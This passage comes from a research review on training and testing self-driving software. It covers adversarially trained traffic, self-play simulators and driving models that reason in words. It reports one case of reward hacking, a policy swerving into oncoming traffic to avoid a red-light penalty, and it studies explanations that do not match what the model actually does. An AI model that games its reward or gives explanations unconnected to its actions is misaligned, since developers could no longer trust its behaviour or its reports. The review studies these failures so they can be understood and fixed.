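In one generated crash, a vehicle cut in front of the car and made it brake. Another vehicle changed lanes 2.8 seconds later, and the car crashed. Ordinary RL would have to carry the reward back from the crash through 28 uncritical steps, each with its own inaccurate value estimate. Dense RL links the two manoeuvres directly.

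Removing uncritical states does not bias the policy gradient, because all actions in those states have the same expected return, so their updates cancel out on average. It also makes the gradient less noisy, for the reason given in Liu and Feng's variance theorem.

To test the method, Feng and colleagues trained eight simulated vehicles to cause a car to crash. Each vehicle could brake, accelerate or change lanes every tenth of a second, and a crash earned 20 points. Dense RL discarded 80.5% of the episodes and 99.3% of the steps and learned to cause crashes, while ordinary RL, using the same algorithm on all the data, made no progress.

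Measuring how often crashes would happen in natural traffic requires importance weights and is harder than causing crashes. To make this measurement, the network controls only the probability that the most threatening vehicle will make a hostile move at a critical moment. Everything else follows models of human driving based on large sets of recordings. Nearly all the factors in an episode's weight therefore equal 1, which keeps their product from growing very large. The reward is higher for traffic that keeps the variance of the final estimate small.

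The researchers also used a fixed policy to collect the training data, with a 1% chance of a hostile move. When the network collected its own data, the estimated crash rate came out too low. If the network stops making a certain manoeuvre, the crashes it would have caused never enter the training data, and nothing in the data shows that they are missing.

The table compares how many runs each kind of traffic needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence:

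| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Simulated highway trip, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the 400-metre test, the car crashed about once in 6 million runs in natural traffic and once in 310 in trained traffic. After weighting, the two crash-rate estimates agreed, and so did the mix of crash types. The same trained traffic could also be used, without retraining, to test a second driving model about 1,000 times faster than with natural traffic. This is useful for companies that release new software every few weeks.

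In the track tests, a real Lincoln sedan running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among virtual vehicles. The top of the claimed speed-up range of 1,000 to 100,000 times comes from these tests, which used simpler traffic models than the highway simulations. With the detailed models, Feng and colleagues expected to need around 10,000 runs instead of 10 million, and this speed-up of about 1,000 times is the better guide to what the method can save.

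The car also received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the tests measured how well it made decisions, not whether it could detect a hazard with its cameras. Only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles varied, so a car that cannot recognise a person lying in the road could do well in all of these tests.

### Training the driver

Dense RL trained the surrounding traffic, while the car's own software stayed the same. Feng and colleagues left training the car for future study. A Michigan Engineering news release, *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*, likewise describes faster training as something the work makes possible.

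The method is harder to apply to the car because each improvement changes which situations are dangerous, so engineers have to keep updating the traffic. A one-second window may also be too short. A hostile vehicle can cause a crash within a second, but a careful driver often prevents one much earlier, for instance by slowing down before a blind corner. The filter might discard that decision as not critical. Finally, a car trained only on dangerous moments might learn to drive as if every nearby vehicle were about to cut in.

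Recent systems use ideas similar to those in dense RL. *RAD* (Gao et al., 2025) trains a driving policy by RL in realistic reconstructions of recorded scenes, with rewards designed around dangerous events, and adds imitation learning to keep the driving human-like. The policy collided a third as often as policies trained by imitation alone. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) trains an opponent to disturb what the car perceives, concentrating on the few moments when an error could cause a crash. The driving policy learns to withstand these disturbances while still making good progress.

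World Engine, by Li and colleagues, comes closest to training a driving policy on its own rare failures. The researchers trained a policy by imitation on about 52,000 scenes from nuPlan, a public driving dataset. They then ran it on the same scenes and found 5,340 in which it hit something or left the road. They generated simulated variations of these scenes and selected the moments of failure or near-failure for further training by RL. A penalty for straying too far from the original policy, together with ordinary driving data, helped preserve its normal behaviour.

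On 288 difficult test scenes, the retrained policy improved about as much as Li and colleagues would expect from 14 times as much imitation data. They extrapolated this figure, since their largest imitation dataset was only twice the size of the one they started with. Further training on recordings of rare events helped more in difficult scenes than further training on recordings of common events.

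The team also applied the method to a Huawei driving system that had learned from 80,000 hours of recordings. Further training on one million generated clips and five million ordinary ones reduced collisions in simulation by up to 45.5%. This mixture contains far more dangerous situations than real driving does, and no importance weights correct for the difference. That is acceptable for training, where the aim is a safer car, but the share of failures in such a mixture would not indicate how often the car would crash on real roads.

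In a 200-kilometre road test, nobody had to take over from the retrained system. By the rule of three, this rules out only takeover rates above about one per 67 kilometres.

The failures that World Engine learned from were also far more common than the fallen motorcyclist. The original nuPlan policy failed in about one training scene in ten. If it had failed in one scene in a million, the researchers would have needed more than five billion scenes to find as many failures.

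## Simulated traffic and synthetic rare events

World Engine could only vary failures that it had found in recorded scenes. A simulator that generates its own traffic does not have this limit, because engineers can run it for as long as they can pay for the computers. Apple's Gigaflow produces a million kilometres of simulated driving for less than $5. Simulated driving is a worthwhile substitute for scarce real driving only if what a policy learns in the simulator also works on real roads.

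### Gigaflow

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without any recordings of human drivers. They used self-play, so the traffic around each simulated car consisted of copies of the same policy.

Gigaflow is fast because it has no images. Every road user is a rectangle moving on a map. The policy receives numbers that describe its own movement, the nearby lanes, road edges and stop lines, and the position, size and speed of other road users. It does not receive their destinations. One machine with eight GPUs simulates 38,400 separate worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. Training works as follows:

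1. The program places road users at random on one of 128 maps, which are stretched, skewed or mirrored versions of eight artificial road networks, and gives each a destination.
2. It chooses each road user's size and reward weights at random. The reward is positive for reaching the destination and negative for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. A road user with a low weight on collisions drives recklessly.
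3. It makes up to 5% of them occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.
4. One shared network drives them all, and RL updates it from everyone's experience except that of the erratic drivers in step 3.

As the policy improves, most steps become uneventful and contribute almost nothing to training, which is the problem that dense RL addresses. Gigaflow compares the result of each action with a second network's prediction and discards the steps where the two are close. This removed about 80% of the steps and more than doubled the speed of training. In a shorter experiment without this filter, the policy scored lower on one benchmark and failed to reach up to 5% of its destinations in time.

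The full run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. The fleet of 1,000 cars from the earlier example would need 11 years to drive as far. Some skills took a lot of training. When an obstruction forced several lanes of a highway to merge into one, cars in the far lane still sometimes got stuck after 10 billion steps, but all of them got through after 100 billion.

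The finished policy beat the best earlier systems on three public benchmarks without training on any of them. One of these, Waymax, uses 44,097 eight-second scenes from Waymo's recordings. The policy had 187 collisions in these scenes, and the team judged that it could have avoided only five. In most of the others, a vehicle controlled by the benchmark drove into the policy's car, or the scene began with two road users already overlapping.

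The best-known result is that the policy drove more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years, between incidents, counting both collisions and departures from the road. The team cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States. But the policy's result comes from calmer traffic than it trained in. Every driver was a copy of the policy with cautious settings. The copies made decisions 15 times a second instead of about three, and the team removed the random disturbances to their movement.

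The policy had five avoidable collisions in 98 hours of Waymax scenes, or about one every 20 hours, compared with one incident every 153,000 hours among cautious copies of itself. Waymo's scenes are harder than average driving because they contain many merges and turns across traffic, but the gap is so wide that we can learn little from the 3 million kilometres about how the policy would perform among other drivers.

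Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that, at such low incident rates, extremely rare programming errors in the simulator, when present, caused most of the remaining incidents. For example, the map files had gaps between lanes, some less than a millimetre wide, and the simulator counted a car as having left the road if one of its corners fell in a gap.

In Gigaflow, a fallen motorcyclist would be a stationary rectangle about two metres long, and the policy would probably steer around it as it does around any obstacle. As in Feng and colleagues' track tests, the policy never has to recognise a person from camera images.

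### An attempt to repeat the approach

In August 2026, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, reported an attempt to build a similar system at the University of Tartu in Estonia. They eventually want to use it in a real car in Tartu, so they trained on a map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. They tried two network designs, Deep Sets and a Transformer, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The first three scores below come from sets of routes in CARLA, a public driving simulator, and run from 0 to 100:

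| | Gigaflow | Deep Sets | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving in training | 9,500 years | 630 years | 57 years |
| CARLA testing routes | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| LAV routes | 99 | 27 | 17 |
| Longest6 routes | 92 | 18 | 23 |
| Waymax scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 4.32% | 2.20% |

The attempt does not refute Gigaflow's results, because the maps, networks and amount of training all differed. On the CARLA routes, the Transformer hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did, but often broke traffic rules.

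The team examined 110 of the policy's red-light violations. About 84% arose because CARLA and the training simulator define a violation differently. In the rest, the car swerved into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line. The training program penalised cars only for crossing a red stop line, and the line covered only the lane leading into the junction. This swerving is reward hacking, where a policy earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. Gigaflow treats traffic lights much the same way but ran very few red lights, and Sisask and colleagues have no explanation for the difference.

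The policy also failed to learn who has priority. The team set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter. At crosswalks, the policy stopped for 39% of waiting pedestrians. Copies of the same policy can avoid each other with any convention they share, but a human driver on a main road expects the car on the side road to wait.

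### Self-play from camera images

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, extended self-play to policies that drive from images. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws a crude three-dimensional view for each car, with road users as plain boxes, lanes as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. Networks that process images are slow to run, which makes the billions of trials that RL needs too expensive. The team therefore trained in three stages:

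1. A small teacher network learned by self-play from lists of positions, as in Gigaflow, over 25 billion steps.
2. A student network drove every car in Gigapixel from the drawn images. In each situation it got into, the teacher supplied the path to follow, and the student learned to copy that path.
3. The team paired real photographs with Gigapixel's drawings of the same scenes. They then retrained only the part of the student that interprets images, so that a photograph and its drawing led to the same driving.

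In the second stage, the teacher also demonstrates how to recover from the student's own mistakes, which avoids a weakness of ordinary imitation learning. In a test with a simpler network, this method needed about 3,000 times fewer steps than RL from images to reach a given score.

The real-world tests used recorded camera data, and the network did not drive a physical car. In HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real street scenes, the self-play network scored 38.5, and the same network trained to imitate human drivers scored 35.7. For a version that planned only one path at a time, self-play scored 33.2 and imitation 20.7. On a second benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, self-play scored 50.1 and imitation 48.3, but imitation with added synthetic examples of recovery reached 54.7.

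Self-play scored lower than imitation, 21.6 to 32.5, in HUGSIM's most extreme scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a collision. Rowe and colleagues found that the imitation network tended to drive fast and outran the attackers, while the self-play network gave way and got stuck. Across all the scenes, the self-play network collided at an average of 1.95 metres per second and the imitation network at 5.27, so imitation's higher score in the extreme scenes did not reflect safer driving.

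Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that boxes and strips cannot represent debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting. A fallen motorcyclist would appear as another box, and the third stage would need photographs of people lying in the road, or of something similar enough, to connect that box with what a camera sees. Self-play can provide endless practice at avoiding obstacles, but examples for learning to recognise them are still scarce.

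### Generated camera data

World models could supply some of the missing images. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and generates camera images with matching laser-scanner data. Engineers can request a scene by describing it in words, and Waymo's examples included a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. In the announcement, Waymo did not report measurements of how the generated scenes affect driving. If Waymo's laser scanners have never recorded an elephant, engineers have no real readings to check the generated ones against.

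*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates much less of the scene, because it starts from real footage of the event. Many rare events are recorded only in dashcam videos with a single forward view, while self-driving cars use several cameras. The method estimates the camera's movement from such a video and then generates the missing side and rear views.

To test whether generated views are good enough for training, they used Alpamayo R1, an existing driving model that takes images from four cameras. They trained it further on different data and ran it in closed-loop simulations of rare events, such as roadworks and unusual vehicles:

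| Further training | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| None | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random recordings | 11.1% |
| Rare events with real side views | 0.0% |
| Rare events with generated side views | 0.0% |
| Rare events with generated side views, including Waymo videos | 5.6% |

Generated views therefore worked about as well as real ones, but the test was small. Liu and colleagues describe 53 test events, but the percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 18. Seeing no collisions in 18 cases rules out only collision rates above about 15%. If the true rate were 11.1%, the rate with random recordings, the chance of seeing none would still be 12%. The random recordings also account for most of the improvement, so the test provides little evidence that rare events were necessary.

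Adding the Waymo videos raised scores for cyclists, roadworks and unusual vehicles but lowered them for complex junctions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the collections. Their main source had 62 scenes in which a police officer or worker directs traffic, while the Waymo videos had none, and a tool that fills in missing views cannot supply events that were never recorded.

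Adding more dangerous synthetic scenes to the training data does not always help either. *RiskStage* (2026) generated dangerous variants of recorded scenes and trained three driving models on different proportions of recordings and variants. When scored against recordings, all three models had the fewest collisions in dangerous scenes after training on the variants alone. In closed-loop tests, they did best when the variants made up 25% or 50% of the training data.

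### Training against an attacker

Dense RL used hostile traffic to test a driving policy. Adversarial training uses such traffic to train the policy. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces one such method, ADV-0. It starts from recorded Waymo scenes and repeats these steps:

1. A model of natural driving proposes several paths for a vehicle near the car.
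2. The program estimates the total reward that the driving policy would get against each path. To save time, it compares the path with the policy's recent drives in the same scene instead of running a new simulation.
3. It selects a path at random, with a probability proportional to e^(−estimated reward/τ). When τ is small, it nearly always selects the most damaging path.
4. The driving policy trains against the selected path.
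5. The path model learns to propose damaging paths more often, with a penalty for moving too far from natural driving.

The attacker lowers the policy's total reward, not just its chance of avoiding a crash, so its attacks also make the car stall at a junction or leave its route. Results were worse when the attacker almost always chose the worst path than when τ was moderate, probably because the attacks overwhelmed the policy early in training.

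Policies trained with ADV-0 crashed in 24% of scenes, averaged over five kinds of test traffic, compared with 32% for policies trained only on replayed recordings. Four of the five kinds contained artificial attacks, so the researchers also searched Waymo's recordings for scenes that had been risky in reality, including those with vehicles less than 0.4 seconds from a collision, very hard braking or unusual paths.

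With traffic that reacted to the car, ADV-0 policies had near misses in 63% of these scenes, and their shortest time to a collision averaged about 1.0 second. The replay-trained policies had near misses in 90% of the scenes and averaged 0.6 seconds. This is stronger evidence than success against artificial attacks because the dangers arose on real roads, although the tests were simulated. Near misses remained common even after adversarial training.

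The paper also proves a lower bound on performance in real traffic:

real return ≥ return against the attacker − (√2 × γ × V / (1 − γ)) × √D

Here V is the highest possible return, γ is the discount factor, and D measures how far the attacker's traffic departs from the model of natural driving. The proof assumes real traffic also stays close to that model. Even then, the bound is too loose to guarantee safety. With γ at 0.99 and D at only 0.01, the subtracted term is 14 times V, so the bound would hold even for a policy that always crashed.

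A broader problem is that a generator needs a numerical definition of danger. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that such a generator can produce physically impossible scenes or implausible behaviour, and that progress on those scenes may not reduce real risk. ADV-0's penalty for unnatural driving makes such output less likely, but it also steers the attacker away from behaviour that is rare in the recordings.

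### Human reactions, frequencies and physics

Simulated road users react as they were programmed or trained to. When a motorcyclist falls, a passer-by may run into the road to help, and the driver behind may stop and open a door. Gigaflow's pedestrians are small rectangles controlled by copies of the driving policy, each heading for its own destination, so none of them would run to help. *SPACeR* (2025) describes the difference between self-play drivers and human ones as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads. It therefore also rewards the policy for behaving as a large model of human driving predicts.

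Adding a little human driving data to self-play can considerably reduce collisions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trained one policy by self-play alone on 100 maps, and it caused a collision in 28.9% of tests among rule-based traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 16.8%, while adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%.

Designers also choose how often each event happens. Gigaflow switches off every traffic light in a fifth of its episodes, and no red light lasts longer than ten seconds. RL discounts future rewards, so a policy trained with long red lights might learn to run them. Such choices can be sensible for training, but the crash rate in this traffic does not predict the real one. Importance sampling could correct the simulated rate only if the true frequency of each event were known, and that has to come from real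 driving.

Differences in physics can cause policies to fail even when they move from one simulator to another. In early experiments in Tartu, cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds until Sisask and colleagues limited the grip of their tyres. The trained policies then made no real progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently to the controls, until the team randomly varied the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training.

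Cusumano-Towner and colleagues accept that Gigaflow's policy would need special techniques to work outside simulation, and cite drone racing as a case where such techniques have succeeded. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a drone called Swift in simulation in less than an hour on a desktop computer. They then recorded real flights, measured how the drone's movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, added these differences to the simulator and continued training. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

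This correction was practical because a short flight around the track contains the conditions that matter in a race. Engineers would have to record real cars skidding on black ice to correct a car simulator for it in the same way. Swift also crashed in most of the ten races it lost, which is acceptable for a racing drone but not for a car.

### Why variety is not coverage

A simulator can produce an event only if someone has thought of it or recorded something like it. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *TerraZero* that Gigaflow has no construction zones, groups of crashed vehicles, cars parked at the kerb or jaywalking pedestrians. Their simulator, from the company Applied Intuition, adds all of these. Engineers can freely combine its eight generators of extra road users on real maps. A policy trained in it achieved the top score on InterPlan, a benchmark of difficult traffic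 interactions.

Wu and colleagues write that a single map yields "an effectively unbounded supply of training scenarios", but such a supply can still lack most kinds of danger. Eight generators give 256 combinations, and random speeds and positions turn each combination into endless variants. But an event that no generator can produce will never appear, however long the simulator runs. The examples that Wu and colleagues list do not include a person lying in the road. If a simulator covered 1,000 of the 100,000 kinds of surprise in the harder of Koopman's two cases, it could produce billions of different scenes without including any of the other 99,000 kinds.

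Adding more of the same kind of variety to a simulator can also stop helping. Extra maps, for example, add new road layouts but no new kinds of behaviour. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, policies trained on 10 maps without human data caused a collision in 42.8% of tests. The figure fell to 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.2% with 10,000, but was 3.8% with 50,000.

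The events a world model generates depend on the recordings used to train it and on what engineers think to request. Nobody writes a list of the possible events, so gaps are harder to see. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* notes that there is still no standard way to measure how much of the long tail the generated data covers.

Engineers can fill that gap with real surprises, but not by counting different scenes. Whenever a fleet meets a surprise, they could check whether the simulator could already produce it before adding it to the simulator. If 20 of the last 300 surprises had been missing, about one in 15 future surprises would probably be missing too. If none had been, the rule of three would put the missing share below 1%, as long as future surprises resemble past ones. The test requires surprises from real driving.

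## Whether pretraining and reasoning can stand in for examples

People can often cope with dangers that nobody has prepared them for. Liu and Feng observe that most people learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, and suggest that future driving software might also work without large amounts of driving data. It would have to combine sensor data with expectations drawn from general knowledge. Large vision-language models, which train on text and images from the internet, are the most obvious source of that knowledge.

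### A learner driver's head start

The hundred hours leave out what a learner driver already knows. Someone who starts at 17 has been awake for about 100,000 hours and has learned how objects move, what people tend to do and what injures them. A network that starts with random parameters has to learn all of this from driving data alone.

If the machine also gets a head start, we can compare it with a human learner in two ways. The first is to count all experience. Goldberg estimates that a person would need 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, which is nearly 9,000 times a learner's waking life. On this count the machine is far less efficient. The second is to count only the driving data that a pretrained model still needs. This comparison is more useful for rare events because recordings of fallen motorcyclists are scarce, unlike web data.

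Xu and colleagues ran an experiment of this second kind by further training Gemini Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, on 2,037 clips of rare driving scenes, about 11 hours in total. Waymo gave it no other driving training. On their benchmark, where scores run from 4 to 10, the model scored slightly below 7.54, and the best published system has since reached 8.14. A pretrained model can therefore learn to propose plausible paths from very little driving data. But this model never controlled a car, whereas a human learner can drive alone after a hundred hours.

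The strongest driving models still use far more data. *Alpamayo-R1*, a 2025 paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, about as many hours as a 14-year-old has been awake. Nebot and Berrio Perez say recent models can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles because they were trained on millions of hours of driving data, but they give no measurements of how well the models do so.

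### How general knowledge could replace examples

To recognise a fallen motorcyclist, a network must be able to recognise people and motorcycles despite changes in light and viewpoint. It learns most of this from pretraining on web images, where it learns to turn each image into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for images of similar things. For a new task, it then only has to learn which of those numbers matter, and this can take far fewer examples.

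Some tasks need no new examples. OpenAI's model CLIP pairs an image network with a text network. Training makes a photograph and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a new image, a program compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish" and picks the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot recognition.

A vision-language model that generates text could also work out what to do. For the fallen motorcyclist, the reasoning might run as follows:

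1. A person is lying in the lane next to a motorcycle.
2. The person may be unable to move, and others may run into the road to help.
3. The car should stop before reaching them.
4. The planned path brakes in time.

The training data may contain plenty of material for each step of the reasoning even if it lacks the whole scene. Hao (2026) argues in *The next generation of driverless cars will have to think* that a system trained to consider what could happen has a better chance of coping with such scenes than one trained on what usually happens. But every step has to work. If each of four steps independently succeeds 99% of the time, the chain fails about once in 25 attempts. For the chain to fail only once in 1,000 encounters, each step could fail at most about once in 4,000.

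### Rare concepts in web data

Even pretraining depends on examples. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained on web data can handle concepts that rarely appear in that data. They collected 4,029 concepts, including objects, places and activities, from 27 standard tests, and counted how often each appeared in five training collections of 3 million to 400 million captioned images. An image counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model found it in the picture.

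The team compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, of which 10 were versions of CLIP and 24 generated images from text. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training images that show the concept)

If b were 5 percentage points, for example, raising accuracy from 50% to 70% would take 10,000 times as many images of the concept.

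One possible explanation is that common concepts have more training images that resemble the test images. To test this, the team removed the 50 million most similar images from a collection of 200 million. Accuracy fell considerably, but the straight line remained. It also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

Udandarao and colleagues then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 versions of CLIP they tried scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for larger models. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

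The study found a correlation, but the team did not test for causation by adding or removing images of a single concept. Rare concepts may also be harder to tell apart, as species of kingbird are. A car's task is easier in one respect, because it can avoid an animal without identifying the species. The counts are for individual concepts, so they can't be used to tell whether a model that recognises motorcyclists and people lying down can also recognise a motorcyclist lying down.

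Newer results suggest that larger models reduce the problem but don't remove it. The largest language models store nearly all the rare facts in Calderon and colleagues' test but often fail to recall them. In 2026, Embacher and colleagues' best image search model still missed most pictures of rare road objects.

### Driving models that reason in words

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are a direct test of the idea. They generate a short explanation, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", and then the car's path for the next six seconds. The path generator receives the explanation along with the camera images and the car's recent movements.

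For *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA fine-tuned the same pretrained network on the same driving clips, with and without written explanations. It measured the error as the average distance between the recorded drive and the closest of six predicted paths. Explanations reduced the error by 5% in ordinary scenes, from 0.83 to 0.79 metres, and by 13% in difficult ones, from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. In a separate experiment on ordinary scenes, using 20 times as many clips reduced the error by 14%. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that explanations can help as much as a lot of extra data.

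NVIDIA also ran both versions in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. The test used 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Kilometres between incidents | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| Kilometres between at-fault incidents | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

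The car left the road less often with reasoning. NVIDIA also reports 25% fewer close encounters, but this is a fall from 4% to 3% of 75 scenes, or about one scene. The distance between at-fault incidents hardly changed. The other road users replayed their recorded movements, so the test could not measure how well the car negotiates with them.

A larger test used Alpamayo 1.5, a newer model with 10 billion parameters. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, varied how strongly the explanation affects the path. The model builds a path from random noise in a series of small steps. At each step they calculated the movement twice, once with the explanation and once without it, and combined the results:

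movement = movement without explanation + w × (movement with explanation − movement without explanation)

With w = 0 the explanation has no effect, and w = 1 gives the original model. They also trained a small program to choose w at every step, using 120 other scenes in which they could measure how close each choice brought the path to the recorded drive. The results cover 300 ten-second scenes in AlpaSim:

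| Weight on the explanation | Scenes passed | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 254 | 10 |
| 1 | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 262 | 7 |

Removing the explanation increased collisions from 13 to 21. If we treat the runs as independent, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The gap between 21 and 7 is much harder to attribute to chance, but the version with 7 collisions also had extra training. Removing the explanation from a model that has learned to use one may also hurt performance more than training without explanations from the start.

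Half-strength reasoning did about as well as full-strength reasoning in these runs. Seo and Joa also compared planned paths with recorded drives, without letting the car drive. In that comparison, half strength was 10% better than full strength, and removing the reasoning was 3% better than full strength. The reasoning therefore contains useful information, but the original model sometimes relies on it too much.

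None of these versions is close to safe. The best one still had seven at-fault collisions in about 50 minutes of simulated driving.

### Waymo's benchmark of rare scenes

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark of 4,021 clips from the 0.03% of driving that their search selected as challenging. A rare scene often has several acceptable responses, so comparing a planned path with what the driver did could penalise a good plan. Human raters therefore scored three possible paths per scene from 0 to 10, and at least one of the three had to score above 6.

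A planned path that stays close to a rated path gets that path's score. At 25 miles per hour or more, "close" means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, with wider limits after five. Outside these limits the score falls quickly:

score = rating × 0.1^(e − 1)

Here e is the distance from the rated path divided by the limit. A plan that is 1.5 metres to one side of a path rated 10 scores 3.2 at the three-second point. The program takes the best score from the three rated paths at each point, averages the scores for the two points, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

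The entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail don't divide neatly into those that reason in words and those that don't:

| Entry | Reasons in words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.72 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.74 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |

Poutine scored highest in this group, but its designers also used the benchmark's score as the reward in reinforcement learning. AutoVLA's designers instead rewarded their model for staying close to the recorded drive. The entries were also trained on different datasets, so the ranking cannot show how much reasoning contributed.

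By October 2026 the best published score was 8.14, from Alpamayo 1.5 with Seo and Joa's adjustable weight, ahead of 8.08 for the DriveMA system. On a separate set of 358 scenes, the score was 8.24 with a constant weight of 1 and 8.30 with the adjustable weight. Constant weights of 0.25 and 2 gave lower scores of 8.14 and 7.97.

In one of Waymo's experiments, training on rare scenes raised the score only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22, about as much as adding cameras or sampling several answers did. The benchmark is therefore some evidence that general ability can partly replace specific examples.

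A score of 8.14 is weak evidence about safety, though. A plan gets at least 4 points whatever it does and loses only 2 for a single safety violation, so a path with one violation and no other fault could score 8. The planned path also has no effect on what happens next, so the score cannot be converted into a crash rate.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robot arms in homes also test pretraining, because every home has its own layout and objects. Black and colleagues' 2025 policy, π0.5, builds on a pretrained vision-language model, but it still generally did better in unfamiliar homes when its training data came from more locations. Web pretraining did not remove the need for experience of varied homes.

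The benefit of explicit reasoning is less clear for robots. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) compares systems on four simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting a carrot in place. Five systems without reasoning averaged success rates between 1% and 53%. A system that reasons in words averaged 44%, and one that reasons with images averaged 63%. The paper's own system, which reasons in internal numbers instead of words, averaged 69%. But it stacked blocks successfully in only 25% of attempts, and two of the systems without reasoning did better on that task. These systems differ in many other ways, and the tasks don't measure how a robot would handle objects it has never seen.

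### Explanations that do not control the car

A model can write a correct explanation and then drive differently. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that before reinforcement learning, the model's path matched its explanation 62% of the time, according to an automatic check. When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the match rate fell to 53%. Adding a reward for consistency between explanation and path raised the match rate to 85%. Adding another reward for safe paths reduced close encounters from 6.2% to 3.7%, with a match rate of 83%.

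Other researchers have changed the explanation to see whether the path changes with it. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) reversed the stated decision, for instance from stopping for a pedestrian to driving on. They subtracted the effect of rewording the explanation without changing its meaning, because a network may react to any change of wording. Across four driving models, changing the meaning moved the path much less than blanking out the camera images did.

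*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker link between a model's explanation and the path it plans. It tested models with contradictory explanations for the same scene, including emergency braking and hard acceleration. The paths were nearly identical whenever the model had either the camera images or the car's recent movements, and the explanation had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5. An earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), found that removing written reasoning from training changed planning scores only slightly, while removing the car's motion and navigation data lowered them a great deal.

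These results seem to conflict with Seo and Joa's, in which the weight on the explanation affected how many scenes the car passed. Both could be right if the explanation matters in only a few scenes, because an average over all scenes would then hardly change. Those few scenes could be the important ones for safety. But if a car's explanation usually has little effect on its path, engineers can't treat a sensible explanation of a fallen motorcyclist as evidence that the car will stop.

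The explanations also have a long tail, because models learn to write them from examples. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5 rarely or never proposes pulling over, abandoning a sideways manoeuvre, or moving partly out of its lane to get round something, as a car might have to when passing a person lying in the road.

### Confident errors

A model can also give a wrong explanation without expressing any doubt. In one scene from *Alpamayo-R1*, the model overlooked construction barriers and described the situation as straightforward. Reinforcement learning corrected this error. Seo and Joa cite work by Mayumu and colleagues in which fewer than half of a driving model's explanations matched the scene. In an example Seo and Joa show, Alpamayo 1.5 proposed a lane change that the road did not allow and then planned a path to carry it out.

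Part of the problem may come from the training explanations. A writer who already knows what the driver did next can easily give a plausible reason that the scene doesn't support. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) compared explanations that a model wrote with and without access to the recorded future path. People rated the explanations written with access as less faithful to the causes in the scene, and those explanations contained severe fabrications much more often.

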